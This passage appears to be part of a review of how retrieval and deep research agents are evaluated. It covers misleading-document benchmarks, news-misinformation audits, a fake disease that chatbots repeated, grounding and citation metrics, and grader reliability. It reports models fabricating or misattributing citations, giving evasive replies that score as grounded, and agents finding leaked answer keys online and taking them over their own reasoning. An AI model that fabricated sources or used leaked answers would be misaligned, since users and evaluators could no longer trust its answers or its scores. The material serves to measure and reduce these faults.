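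In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for misleading documents. Their dataset, RAGuard, pairs 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates with 16,331 documents from the discussion site Reddit. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already ruled on each claim, and the models had to judge whether the claim was true or false.

GPT-4 labelled each document by judging a claim using only that document as evidence. The document counted as supporting if the verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. GPT-4 could also label the document unrelated. By this method, 72.5% of the documents were unrelated, 16.4% supporting and 11.1% misleading.

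A "misleading" document in RAGuard is therefore one that GPT-4 read before giving a wrong verdict, and it may contain nothing false. In one example, the claim and the post concerned different periods, like the true but inapplicable passages in *MisleadQA*. The label doesn't prove that the document caused the error, because GPT-4 might have misjudged the claim without it. GPT-4o, a related model, was wrong about a third of the claims when it had no documents.

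The table shows accuracy for four of the eight models tested. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| Best-matching document | 64.8% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Five best-matching documents | 65.9% | 68.6% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| Misleading documents only | 46.0% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 33.4% |

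All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it, even though the prompt warned that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. When given the five best-matching documents, models lost between 0.5 and 12.2 points, and at least one of the five was misleading for 44.8% of claims. When given only misleading documents, they lost between 12.8 and 38.5 points, partly because the labelling selected documents that had already accompanied a wrong verdict. All the documents came from Reddit discussions, so these results don't show that searching the whole web makes models worse at checking facts.

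Zeng and colleagues also tested four people on 64 cases. The two with little political knowledge did better with documents than without, and the two with doctoral-level expertise in related fields did about equally well either way. Four people are too few to establish a general difference between people and models.

### Questions chosen because search goes wrong

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes 254 questions that a team of six spent eight months writing so that they would produce poor search results. The team labelled each question by whether a search should return a mixture of right and misleading answers or no right answer at all. The hardest 111 questions form a set called Seal-0. The team kept a question in this set only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout all failed it in 10 to 15 attempts, so the near-zero scores of those models are a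 result of the selection.

GPT-5, which was not used to select the questions, answered 43.2% of Seal-0 correctly with search and 15.3% without. More recent agents have done better. *Bathys* (2026) reports 61.3% for a search agent with only 9 billion parameters, up from about 29% for its base model. The software around the model also affects scores. *EvoSkill* (2026), a method that automatically writes new instructions for an agent, raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 26.6% to 38.7%. One of the new instructions made the agent search exhaustively before answering. Some of the progress could come from agents finding the answers online, since the questions and answers have been public since 2025.

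SealQA questions are hard for reasons besides bad documents, so the scores do not measure how often such documents mislead a model. On the full set of 254 questions, GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with search and only 48.0% when given just the page with the right answer. People with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50.

In SealQA, Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful search results do more harm than conflicting ones. For example, o3 answered 30.0% of questions correctly when the results were unhelpful and 34.7% when they conflicted. GRAB-RAG suggests the opposite, but it gives credit for abstaining when the evidence is missing, whereas SealQA counts only right answers, which are rarer when the search results contain none. o3's two scores, less than five points apart, also come from different sets of questions.

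### How public assistants answer questions about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit of deployed assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded the answers. The main results cover 2,709 answers from the free consumer versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

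| Fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Significant accuracy issue | 20% |

A significant issue is one that could materially mislead a reader. The 45% can include accurate answers with missing or misleading citations, so it is not an error rate. The 20% is closer to the share of wrong answers in a laboratory test, but it includes outdated and invented information, which can appear without a false document.

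The sourcing figure also depends heavily on Gemini. EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini accounts for 18 of the 31 percentage points. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell to 37%, from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025.

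The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome. They produce the news that assistants summarise, their own journalists did the grading, and the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but they would have been more convincing from independent graders who didn't know which assistant had written each answer. The EBU said it wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no follow-up appears to have come out by early December 2026.

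### Repeated tests with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims circulating online. It takes ten claims and writes three prompts for each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard then records whether the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer.

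| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the first and last rows and links the increase in false answers to the spread of web search, which led chatbots to stop declining questions. The share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among prompts that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling in the title.

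The results also vary from month to month. In June, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 94 false answers and 38 non-answers among 330 responses, a combined failure rate of 40%. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put that rate at 25%. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a few easy or hard ones can change the result a great deal. Scores for individual chatbots are based on only 30 answers each. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%, or in three and five answers respectively. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% across 11 chatbots.

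These figures don't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers, because every prompt concerns a known falsehood and a third of the prompts are malicious. They also don't show that a retrieved page caused each failure, because a leading question states the false claim before the chatbot searches, and the chatbot may simply accept it. NewsGuard also has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem. When it published its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), it offered people who work at AI companies a version that names each chatbot.

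### Comparing chatbots with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by NewsGuard and NPR, the US public radio network. Unlike the other audits, it compared the chatbots' answers with what people would have seen in an ordinary search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, and the two organisations wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

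The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. A response counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR also counted how often chatbots failed to challenge a narrative at all, and how often every relevant result on a search engine's first page repeated it. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the responses counted as failures gave useful context and links.

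Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. Its warning that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph, where readers could easily miss it. NPR did not count the response as a debunk.

NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in responses that failed than in those that succeeded. Those sources may have misled the model. Some narratives may also have had little other coverage, which would make state-aligned pages more common in the search results and the narratives harder to refute. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

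Assistants can repeat false claims even after fact-checkers have published corrections. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims before and after publishing fact checks of those claims, and received misinformation both times. The audit can't show whether the models failed to find the fact checks or found them but didn't use them.

### The invented disease

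In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published fabricated studies of it online. The supposed symptoms were red, irritated eyes from too much screen time. The papers contained obvious warnings, including a nonexistent university, a made-up city and the sentence "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), chatbots were presenting the condition as real to users who described their symptoms. Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*, which quotes from *Nature*'s report, lists Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT among those chatbots.

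Three researchers in India also cited the fake studies as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the paper, according to the Nurse.org article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. An invented fact can therefore do harm even if the people who invented it mean it to be harmless, and later documents that repeat it can make it look better supported than it is.

The invented name makes the source of the error unusually easy to trace. If a user describes sore eyes and a chatbot replies "bixonimania", the word must have come from the fake studies or from something that repeated them. The reply is much weaker evidence of this if the user mentioned the disease first. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, researchers put made-up medical terms into descriptions of fictional patients, without planting any documents. The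 chatbots repeated the terms and often explained them confidently. A one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced these errors.

Even when the user hadn't mentioned the disease, the reply doesn't show whether the chatbot found the studies in a search or was trained on them. The short delay makes a search more likely, but only a record of what the chatbot retrieved could settle the question.

This single case shows that a false document on the open web can reach users through several assistants, even when the document contains a statement that it is false. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the reports don't include the number of conversations about sore eyes in which bixonimania never came up. The falsehood also had an easy path, because no honest page had any reason to discuss the disease. A search for its name would have found only the fakes, much like the lone false passage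 in GRAB-RAG. Nobody can repeat the test with the same name, since a search now returns articles about the hoax. A better test would publish dozens of invented facts, vary the number of pages supporting each one, and ask each assistant the same questions before and after publication.

### Why field and laboratory rates differ

Planted-document experiments produce much higher failure rates than most of these observations, largely because they ensure the agent receives a false document. As in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the share of questions on which a false document misleads an agent is how often the results include such a document multiplied by how often the agent then adopts its claim.

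In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 80.4% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. In Cattan and colleagues' collection, misinformation caused a conflict for five of 458 queries, or about 1.1%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.9%, which is only an illustration because five cases are too few for a reliable rate and *DRNoise* made the truth unusually hard to assemble. But it shows how an agent could fail most tests with planted answers and still rarely adopt a false answer in everyday use. NewsGuard's rates are far higher partly because it asks only about falsehoods that are already circulating, so its prompts are much more likely to lead to a false page.

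Audits record the final answer and perhaps its citations, but seldom everything the assistant retrieved, so they can't separate the two factors. A company that runs an assistant could separate them using its own logs. It could take questions on which the assistant repeated a false claim, replay each one several times with the saved search results, and then replay it with the false page replaced by a harmless one. If the claim disappeared only after the replacement, the page was the cause. The test would use documents from real searches, and the logs would also show how often such documents turn up.

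## Telling grounding failures apart from poor answers

A wrong or badly sourced answer can come from a gap in the collection, a failed search, a misread page, a false page or a careless summary. With the log of a run, an experimenter can work out which it was by asking five questions in order:

1. Did the collection contain sufficient evidence for the correct answer?
2. Did the agent retrieve it?
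3. Does each claim in the answer follow from what the agent retrieved?
4. Is the answer correct?
5. Is it complete and useful to the person who asked?

The first two questions concern only evidence for the correct answer, because a false document can also be sufficient as Joren and colleagues define the term. In the drug-trial example, the registry record counts as such evidence, unlike the false news item.

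A "no" to an early question in the list changes how to interpret the answers to later ones. If the registry record is not in the collection, failing to retrieve it is not a search error, and abstaining is the right response. The third question also applies to abstentions, because an agent that abstains is claiming that the retrieved documents do not settle the matter. That claim is false if the agent retrieved the registry record.

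### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents answer the same 100 test questions, and the designers have removed the evidence for ten of those questions. The table groups each agent's runs by the first of the five diagnostic questions that gets a "no". The number of correct answers in each group is in brackets.

| First "no" | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence available | 10 (2) | 10 (2) |
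| 2. Evidence retrieved | 6 (1) | 30 (7) |
| 3. Claims supported | 30 (8) | 6 (2) |
| 4. Answer correct | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
| 5. Complete and useful | 5 (5) | 5 (5) |
| None | 44 (44) | 44 (44) |
| Total | 100 (60) | 100 (60) |

Both agents are 60% accurate, and both have 44 runs without any fault, so counting only fault-free runs would not separate them either. Agent A retrieved the evidence in 84 of the 90 runs where it existed, but in 30 of those 84 it made a claim that did not follow from that evidence. Agent B retrieved the evidence in only 60 runs, and in 54 of them all its claims followed from it.

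The two agents need different fixes. If a better search tool always found the evidence, and each agent used that evidence as well as before, Agent B's supported answers would rise from 54 to 81, but Agent A's would rise only from 54 to 58. The estimate for Agent B is probably too high, because questions whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to answer once it is found.

A suite should still record all five answers for every run, because sorting by the first "no" hides later faults. The second row would include both a run that retrieved only the news item and answered 650 and a run that retrieved nothing useful and made up 500, though only the run that made up 500 made an unsupported claim. The first row can also hide differences between agents. If Agent A abstained on one of its ten questions in that row and Agent B abstained on seven of its ten, Agent B handled missing evidence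 much better.

Real agents can differ in much the same way, as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in Liu and colleagues' study. An experimenter can also test the later questions without the search, as *DRNoise* did by giving GPT-5.4 all the records at once.

### Scoring a report claim by claim

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, and some may be sound while others are not. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) split each report into claims small enough to check individually and tracked which citations belonged to each. They then compared each claim with the documents it cited. If those did not support it, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They called the error misattribution if another retrieved document supported the claim, and fabrication if none did.

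Suppose a report states that a drug trial enrolled 412 patients at 30 hospitals and finished in March, and cites the registry record for all three claims. The record gives the number of patients, so that claim is supported. The number of hospitals is instead in a press release that the agent also read, so that claim is misattributed. No retrieved document gives the finishing date, so that claim is fabricated. "Fabricated" may be too strong, since the date could be true and come from the model's memory.

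Zhan and colleagues applied this check to the reports and visible intermediate work of six deep research systems on 100 tasks. Half of the tasks had short answers, and 25 of those were impossible because the researchers had altered a condition so that nothing satisfied it. The last two columns of the table cover the 50 short-answer tasks. Each system got two attempts at each of these tasks and needed only one to be right.

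| System | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Answerable tasks correct | Impossible tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0% | 80% |

Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity all failed the check on about 22% of claims. However, OpenAI fabricated almost twice as many claims as it misattributed, while Perplexity misattributed more than it fabricated. The systems also differed in completeness, with Gemini neglecting 18.8% of the conditions users set and OpenAI neglecting 4.2%.

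Salesforce had the highest overall accuracy on the short-answer tasks, 40%, but its whole score came from rejecting impossible tasks, and it answered none of the answerable ones correctly. The researchers chose 75 of the tasks because they had caused two other agents the most trouble, so all the error rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

Checking intermediate claims helped locate where errors began. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third of the run. A grader who read only the final report could find the later error and miss the one that caused it.

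Zhan and colleagues also grouped similar retrieved passages and found that agents ignored small groups more often than large ones of comparable relevance (83.6% against 74.4%). Part of this gap may come from the counting method, because a group counted as used if any one of its passages supported a claim, and a large group has more passages that could do so. Any remaining gap would suggest that agents are more likely to overlook a lone refutation than the many copies of the falsehood it refutes.

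### Separate measures for the search and the writing

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores the retriever, which finds the passages, separately from the generator, the model that writes the answer. It splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims and checks each claim against the retrieved passages.

In an invented example, the reference answer makes four claims about a drug trial: it enrolled 412 patients, ran at 30 hospitals, covered five countries, and finished in March. The search returns five passages. Only two contain any of these claims, and together they cover all but the number of countries. A third contains the false claim that all the patients were children. The model's answer gives the right numbers of patients, hospitals and countries, but it repeats the false claim about children and adds that the drug is a tablet, which is wrong and appears in no passage.

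| Measure | Part tested | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Retriever | Reference claims that the passages contain | 3 of 4 |
| Context precision | Retriever | Passages that contain a reference claim | 2 of 5 |
| Context utilization | Generator | Reference claims in the passages that the answer includes | 2 of 3 |
| Faithfulness | Generator | Claims in the answer that the passages support | 3 of 5 |
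| Noise sensitivity | Generator | Claims in the answer that are wrong but supported | 1 of 5 |
| Hallucination | Generator | Claims in the answer that are wrong and unsupported | 1 of 5 |
| Self-knowledge | Generator | Claims in the answer that are correct but unsupported | 1 of 5 |

The false claim about children raises the faithfulness score, so faithfulness should be read alongside noise sensitivity. The generator measures also depend on a thorough reference answer, because a true detail missing from the reference counts as wrong. A research agent searches many times, so the retriever measures should cover everything it retrieved during the run.

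### Checking that the answer meets the request

An answer that says very little can pass every claim check. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The company's financial report would support this reply, but the user would learn nothing from it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and describes a test designed to catch such replies.

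Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, FACTS Grounding, in December 2024. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long response, and an instruction to use only the document. Language models acting as judges first disqualify responses that do not meet the request, then fail any response with even one claim that needs support from the document but lacks it.

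An evasive reply is trivially grounded, so a grounding score published by itself rewards evasion. Checking first whether a response addresses the request removes evasive replies before they can earn credit. The order of the two checks doesn't change which responses pass, since each response has to pass both. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the test as judging grounding first and then failing the responses that missed the request.

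In the first version, disqualifying responses lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the ranks of the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The filter was lenient, because it removed a response only if all three judges rejected it.

The second version, from December 2025, keeps the prompts but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It is part of a larger suite, introduced in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), that also tests memory, web search and answering questions about images. The table compares some of the December 2025 grounding scores with the search scores, which count correct short answers.

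| Model | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 75.3% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score of the 15 models tested. Claude 4.5 Opus, Grok 4 and o3 were within about two points of each other on search but 26 points apart on grounding. Response length may explain some of that gap, because a longer response has more claims that could be unsupported. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, a response with five claims would pass 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36%.

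Newer models have replaced all of these, but the test is still used. *Thomson* (2026) uses the 860 public prompts with three other judges. Changing the judges can shift the scores, so results from the different versions are not comparable.

Both checks matter even more when developers use grounding scores to train models. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes rewarding an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only for factual accuracy. Its grounding score nearly doubled, from 0.242 to 0.473, but its coverage of what a good answer should contain fell from 0.231 to 0.139. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on grounding without losing coverage, so better grounding does not have to reduce coverage. Rewarding the Qwen model only for coverage raised its coverage from 0.268 to 0.421, but its answers contained almost twice as many claims and its grounding fell from 0.149 to 0.082.

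### Citations that exist and citations that support

Many citation checks confirm only that a link leads to a real document. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) went further, testing three models with access to ten biomedical databases on unsettled research questions. These questions had no answer key, so the models' citations had to be judged on their own merits.

Of 4,863 citations, only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to no record. But a model that read the title and abstract of each real source judged that 15.9% did not support the claim they accompanied. In one case, an agent named the right trial of an mRNA vaccine and gave a roughly correct efficacy of about 91%, but the article number it cited belonged to an eye study.

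The 15.9% rate depends on the judge. A second model put it at 10.6%, and people without medical expertise who checked a small sample flagged fewer citations than the first judge. Reading only abstracts does not seem to have inflated the rate, since a check of 149 citations against full texts gave 16.1%.

Whether partial support counts as failure affects the failure rate more than the choice of judge does. By the first judge's labels, 37.4% of the sources fully supported their claim and 46.7% partly supported it. (Jeong elsewhere gives 28.1% for partial support, but only 46.7% makes the shares add up to 100%.) If partial support counted as failure, the failure rate would be 62.6%.

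The reference answers in a test can have grounding failures too. Jeong had a model write reference answers, and nearly all of their citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers did not support the claim they were cited for. A test suite that used such answers as its answer key would penalise agents for citing better sources.

An agent may answer from memory and then add a citation that supports the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Checking whether the source supports the claim cannot reveal this, so detecting it requires evidence about the agent's run.

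### Labelling the steps of a run

The order of events provides some of that evidence. If an agent writes 412 in its reasoning before any search has returned that figure, it did not first get the figure from the registry record.

SeekBench, the benchmark that Shao and colleagues built, follows evidence through a run in this way. Three experts labelled 190 runs, containing more than 1,800 steps, before a language model labelled the much larger set. For each reasoning step, the labels record its purpose and whether retrieved evidence supports its factual content. For each set of search results, they record whether the evidence is clear and whether it is sufficient, and it counts as good only if it is both. From these labels Shao and colleagues calculate three things:

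- Support is the share of reasoning steps that retrieved evidence backs.
- Recovery is the share of runs that have reached good evidence, or end in a correct answer, by a given turn.
- Timing is how closely the agent keeps to the rule of answering when, and only when, its evidence is good.

Support varied with the purpose of the step. Documents supported 56% of the steps in which ASearcher, one of the agents trained by reinforcement learning, summarised findings, but no more than 20% of any agent's planning steps. A low score for planning need not mean that the agent invented something, because a plan such as "next, find the trial's registration number" contains little that a document could support. For the same reason, the best agent's overall support of about 27% does not mean that the other 73% of its steps were false.

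On recovery, agents escaped from poor evidence fastest by refining a query or following up on a result. Repeating a query did little.

The measure of timing is a calibration error. It takes the gap between how often the agent answered and how often it should have at each level of evidence, and weights the gap by how often that level occurred. Suppose evidence is poor in 50% of turns, partial in 20% and good in 30%, and the agent answers in 20%, 40% and 70% of those turns respectively. It should have answered in none, none and all of them, so the error is

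0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Reinforcement learning barely changed this figure, from 0.329 to 0.309, but the kinds of mistake changed a lot. The share of runs that gave an answer without ever reaching good evidence fell from 63.1% to 35.3%, while the share that reached good evidence but gave no answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. A test suite should report both rates because the two mistakes need different fixes.

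Shao and colleagues also gave agents the evidence and reasoning that other agents had collected. When Search-R1 wrote the answers from this material, F1 scores rose by 1.27 points on average. The gain is small, but exchanging evidence between agents helps separate search quality from writing quality.

### Changing or removing the source

An experiment can test an agent's reliance on a source more directly than a log can. The experimenter repeats runs in which the agent retrieved the registry record, cited it and answered 412, but with one thing changed.

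| Change | Result if the answer relied on the record | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the record to read 437 | The answer becomes 437 | Another document may still give 412 |
| Replace the record with a harmless page | The agent no longer answers 412 | The agent may find 412 elsewhere |
| Remove all documents (closed-book run) | The agent usually cannot answer 412 | A model that knows 412 may still have read the record |

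Editing the record gives the clearest result, because a model is very unlikely to produce 437 from memory. The experimenter has to change every copy of the figure in the collection and leave the rest of the record intact. The experimenter also has to repeat the test with the unedited record, since agents do not always give the same answer twice.

Suppose the agent is run 40 times with the edited record and answers 437, the edited value, in 26 runs, 412, the original value, in ten, and something else in four. It relied on the record in about 65% of runs. In the ten runs where it answered 412, its citations to the record no longer support its answer, which suggests that it was answering from memory. If it also departs from 412 in two of 40 runs with the original record, some of the four other answers are probably ordinary variation.

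In this test, answering 437 shows that an agent reads its sources, but if the same edit were used in a test of misleading documents, that answer would mean the agent had adopted a planted falsehood. An agent that always follows its documents would get a perfect score for reliance and the worst possible score for resistance, so a suite should not combine the two scores.

Removing the source better tests what the agent does without support. For example, Opus 5.5 still gave many correct answers after the researchers hid the source articles.

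Jeong ran a version of the closed-book test on 657 hard questions. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the weighted points on a checklist written for that question. GLM-5.1 passed 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without, and GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. Because the confidence intervals overlap, Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5.5, because intervals can overlap even when a difference is real. Its gap of 5.9 points is about 2.2 times the standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

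For GLM-5.1, one likely reason is that it often didn't use its tools. On a related set of hard questions, it made no tool call in 65% of runs. More surprisingly, its answers without tools did at least as well as its answers with tools on the checklist items that required real cited evidence. A model without tools can cite only from memory, so those items cannot have measured its use of retrieved documents. The scores with tools alone would not have revealed this weakness in the checklist.

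### A faithful report of a false source

Suppose an agent finds only the false news item and cites it for the answer 650. The link works, the page supports the claim, and the answer meets the request. If an experimenter changes the figure on the page to 700, the agent answers 700, and if the page is removed, the agent no longer gives a figure. The agent passes every test of support and reliance even though its original answer is wrong.

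Two of the five questions reveal the error. The second shows that the agent never retrieved the registry record, and the fourth shows that 650 is wrong. Designers must know the truth to answer either question. Zhan and colleagues' support scores do not reveal the error because they compare claims only with what the agent retrieved. In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the score and require a response to follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model knows. A high score on that benchmark is good evidence that a model reads carefully, but it doesn't show whether the model would resist false documents.

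A suite can show this limit by publishing the share of fully supported answers that are wrong. Both invented agents gave wrong answers in five of the 54 runs (9%) where they had the true evidence and made only supported claims. If the designers added a persuasive false document to every question, that share could rise sharply while the support scores stayed the same.

When there is no answer key, the closest substitute is to check each claim against documents the agent did not choose. But a checker that searches the same collection as the agent can find the same false page, as the second agent could in Zhu and colleagues' test of defences.

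## Grader errors, leaked answers and sample size

A suite with well-chosen questions and documents can still produce misleading numbers. The grader may misjudge the answers, the agent may find the answer key online, and a difference between two conditions may be due to chance.

### Testing the graders

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested 14 language models as graders of research agents. They took runs and reports from existing agents and had a language model insert one fault into each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that each edited version contained the intended fault and that the original did not. This produced 472 pairs: 140 with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in its final report.

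| Where | Fault | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Repeated search | The agent looks up the same dark-matter experiment again instead of moving on to another |
| Reasoning | Invented evidence | A plan for explaining tax rates gains a made-up finding from the Congressional Budget Office |
| Report | Wrong citation | Two citation numbers trade places |
| Report | False fact | "Selenate" becomes "selenite", a different compound |
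| Report | Poor expression | "A system … admits" becomes "a system … admit" |

Each grader scored the two versions separately and passed only if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the best result for reasoning, at 45.7%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best results for tool use and reports, at 54.5% and 47.5%. Because ties counted as failures, the two results below 50% are not necessarily worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B passed none of the 140 reasoning pairs, probably because it gave both versions the same score in nearly every pair. A tie is reasonable when two reports differ by one ungrammatical verb, but not when one of them contains a false fact.

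Faults involving evidence were among the hardest for graders to catch. No grader passed more than 38.0% of the pairs in which the reasoning invented or left out evidence. The best grader passed 51.9% of the pairs in which an agent made a claim that its sources did not support, but GPT-5.4 passed 10 of the 11 pairs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool. A wrong tool is visible in a single step, whereas to catch an unsupported claim a grader must compare it with documents that may have appeared much earlier.

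Graders did better when they scored only the altered step or passage. GPT-5.4's result for reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result for reports rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. But the experimenters knew where the fault was, and in ordinary use a grader would have to score every step, which gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. More capable graders released since this test may miss fewer faults.

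### Narrower questions for graders

Shao and colleagues had much better results with narrow questions, such as whether retrieved evidence supports a given step. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means that they agree 87.5% of the time. Kappa between model graders and the experts was 0.693 for GPT-4.1, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.754 for GPT-5, compared with 0.811 among the experts themselves. Agreement was this high partly because the researchers dropped or merged labels on which the experts often disagreed, reducing the number from 12 to eight. The kappa of 0.75 can't be compared directly with the 50% in *Time to REFLECT*, because that figure is a pass rate.

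A short answer with a known false value is even easier to grade. In the drug-trial example, the grader only has to check whether the agent gave 412, 650, both or neither, and a program can do most of this. To grade a whole report, the grader must find the claims, match each one with its sources and decide how much each error matters. A suite can make reports easier to grade by asking about one planted claim. Zhu and colleagues did this, and their grader agreed almost perfectly with people.

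Even a good grader can distort a low failure rate. Let *p* be the true rate of false-answer adoption, *s* the share of adoptions that the grader catches, and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as adoptions. The measured rate is

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.04, a true rate of 60% is measured as 58.6%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 8.6%. People can estimate *s* and *f* by labelling a sample of answers, then estimate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). They need a sample from each condition because answers such as "650, although the registry gives 412" are harder to grade and appear mainly when the documents conflict.

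### Answer keys on the open web

An agent that searches the open web can find the test questions and their answers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls internet access a common cause of such leaks in agent evaluations. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 study for Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions. On about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one run, the agent discarded its own calculation in favour of the leaked answer.

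Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this could have changed the total score by only about half a point. But the check matched only web addresses, so it would have missed copies on other sites.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checked what the pages contained. The agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages with both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, but for less than 3% of those in MedQA, another such set. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answers were right 19% of the time before it read such a page and 79% of the time one turn later. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores on the tests they studied by up to 4%.

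Finding leaked answers does not always change an agent's score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. Finding pages that only named the test or hosted its data was not consistently linked to higher accuracy either. Tongyi was more accurate on questions for which its searches returned such pages than on other questions in four of the six question sets, and less accurate in two.

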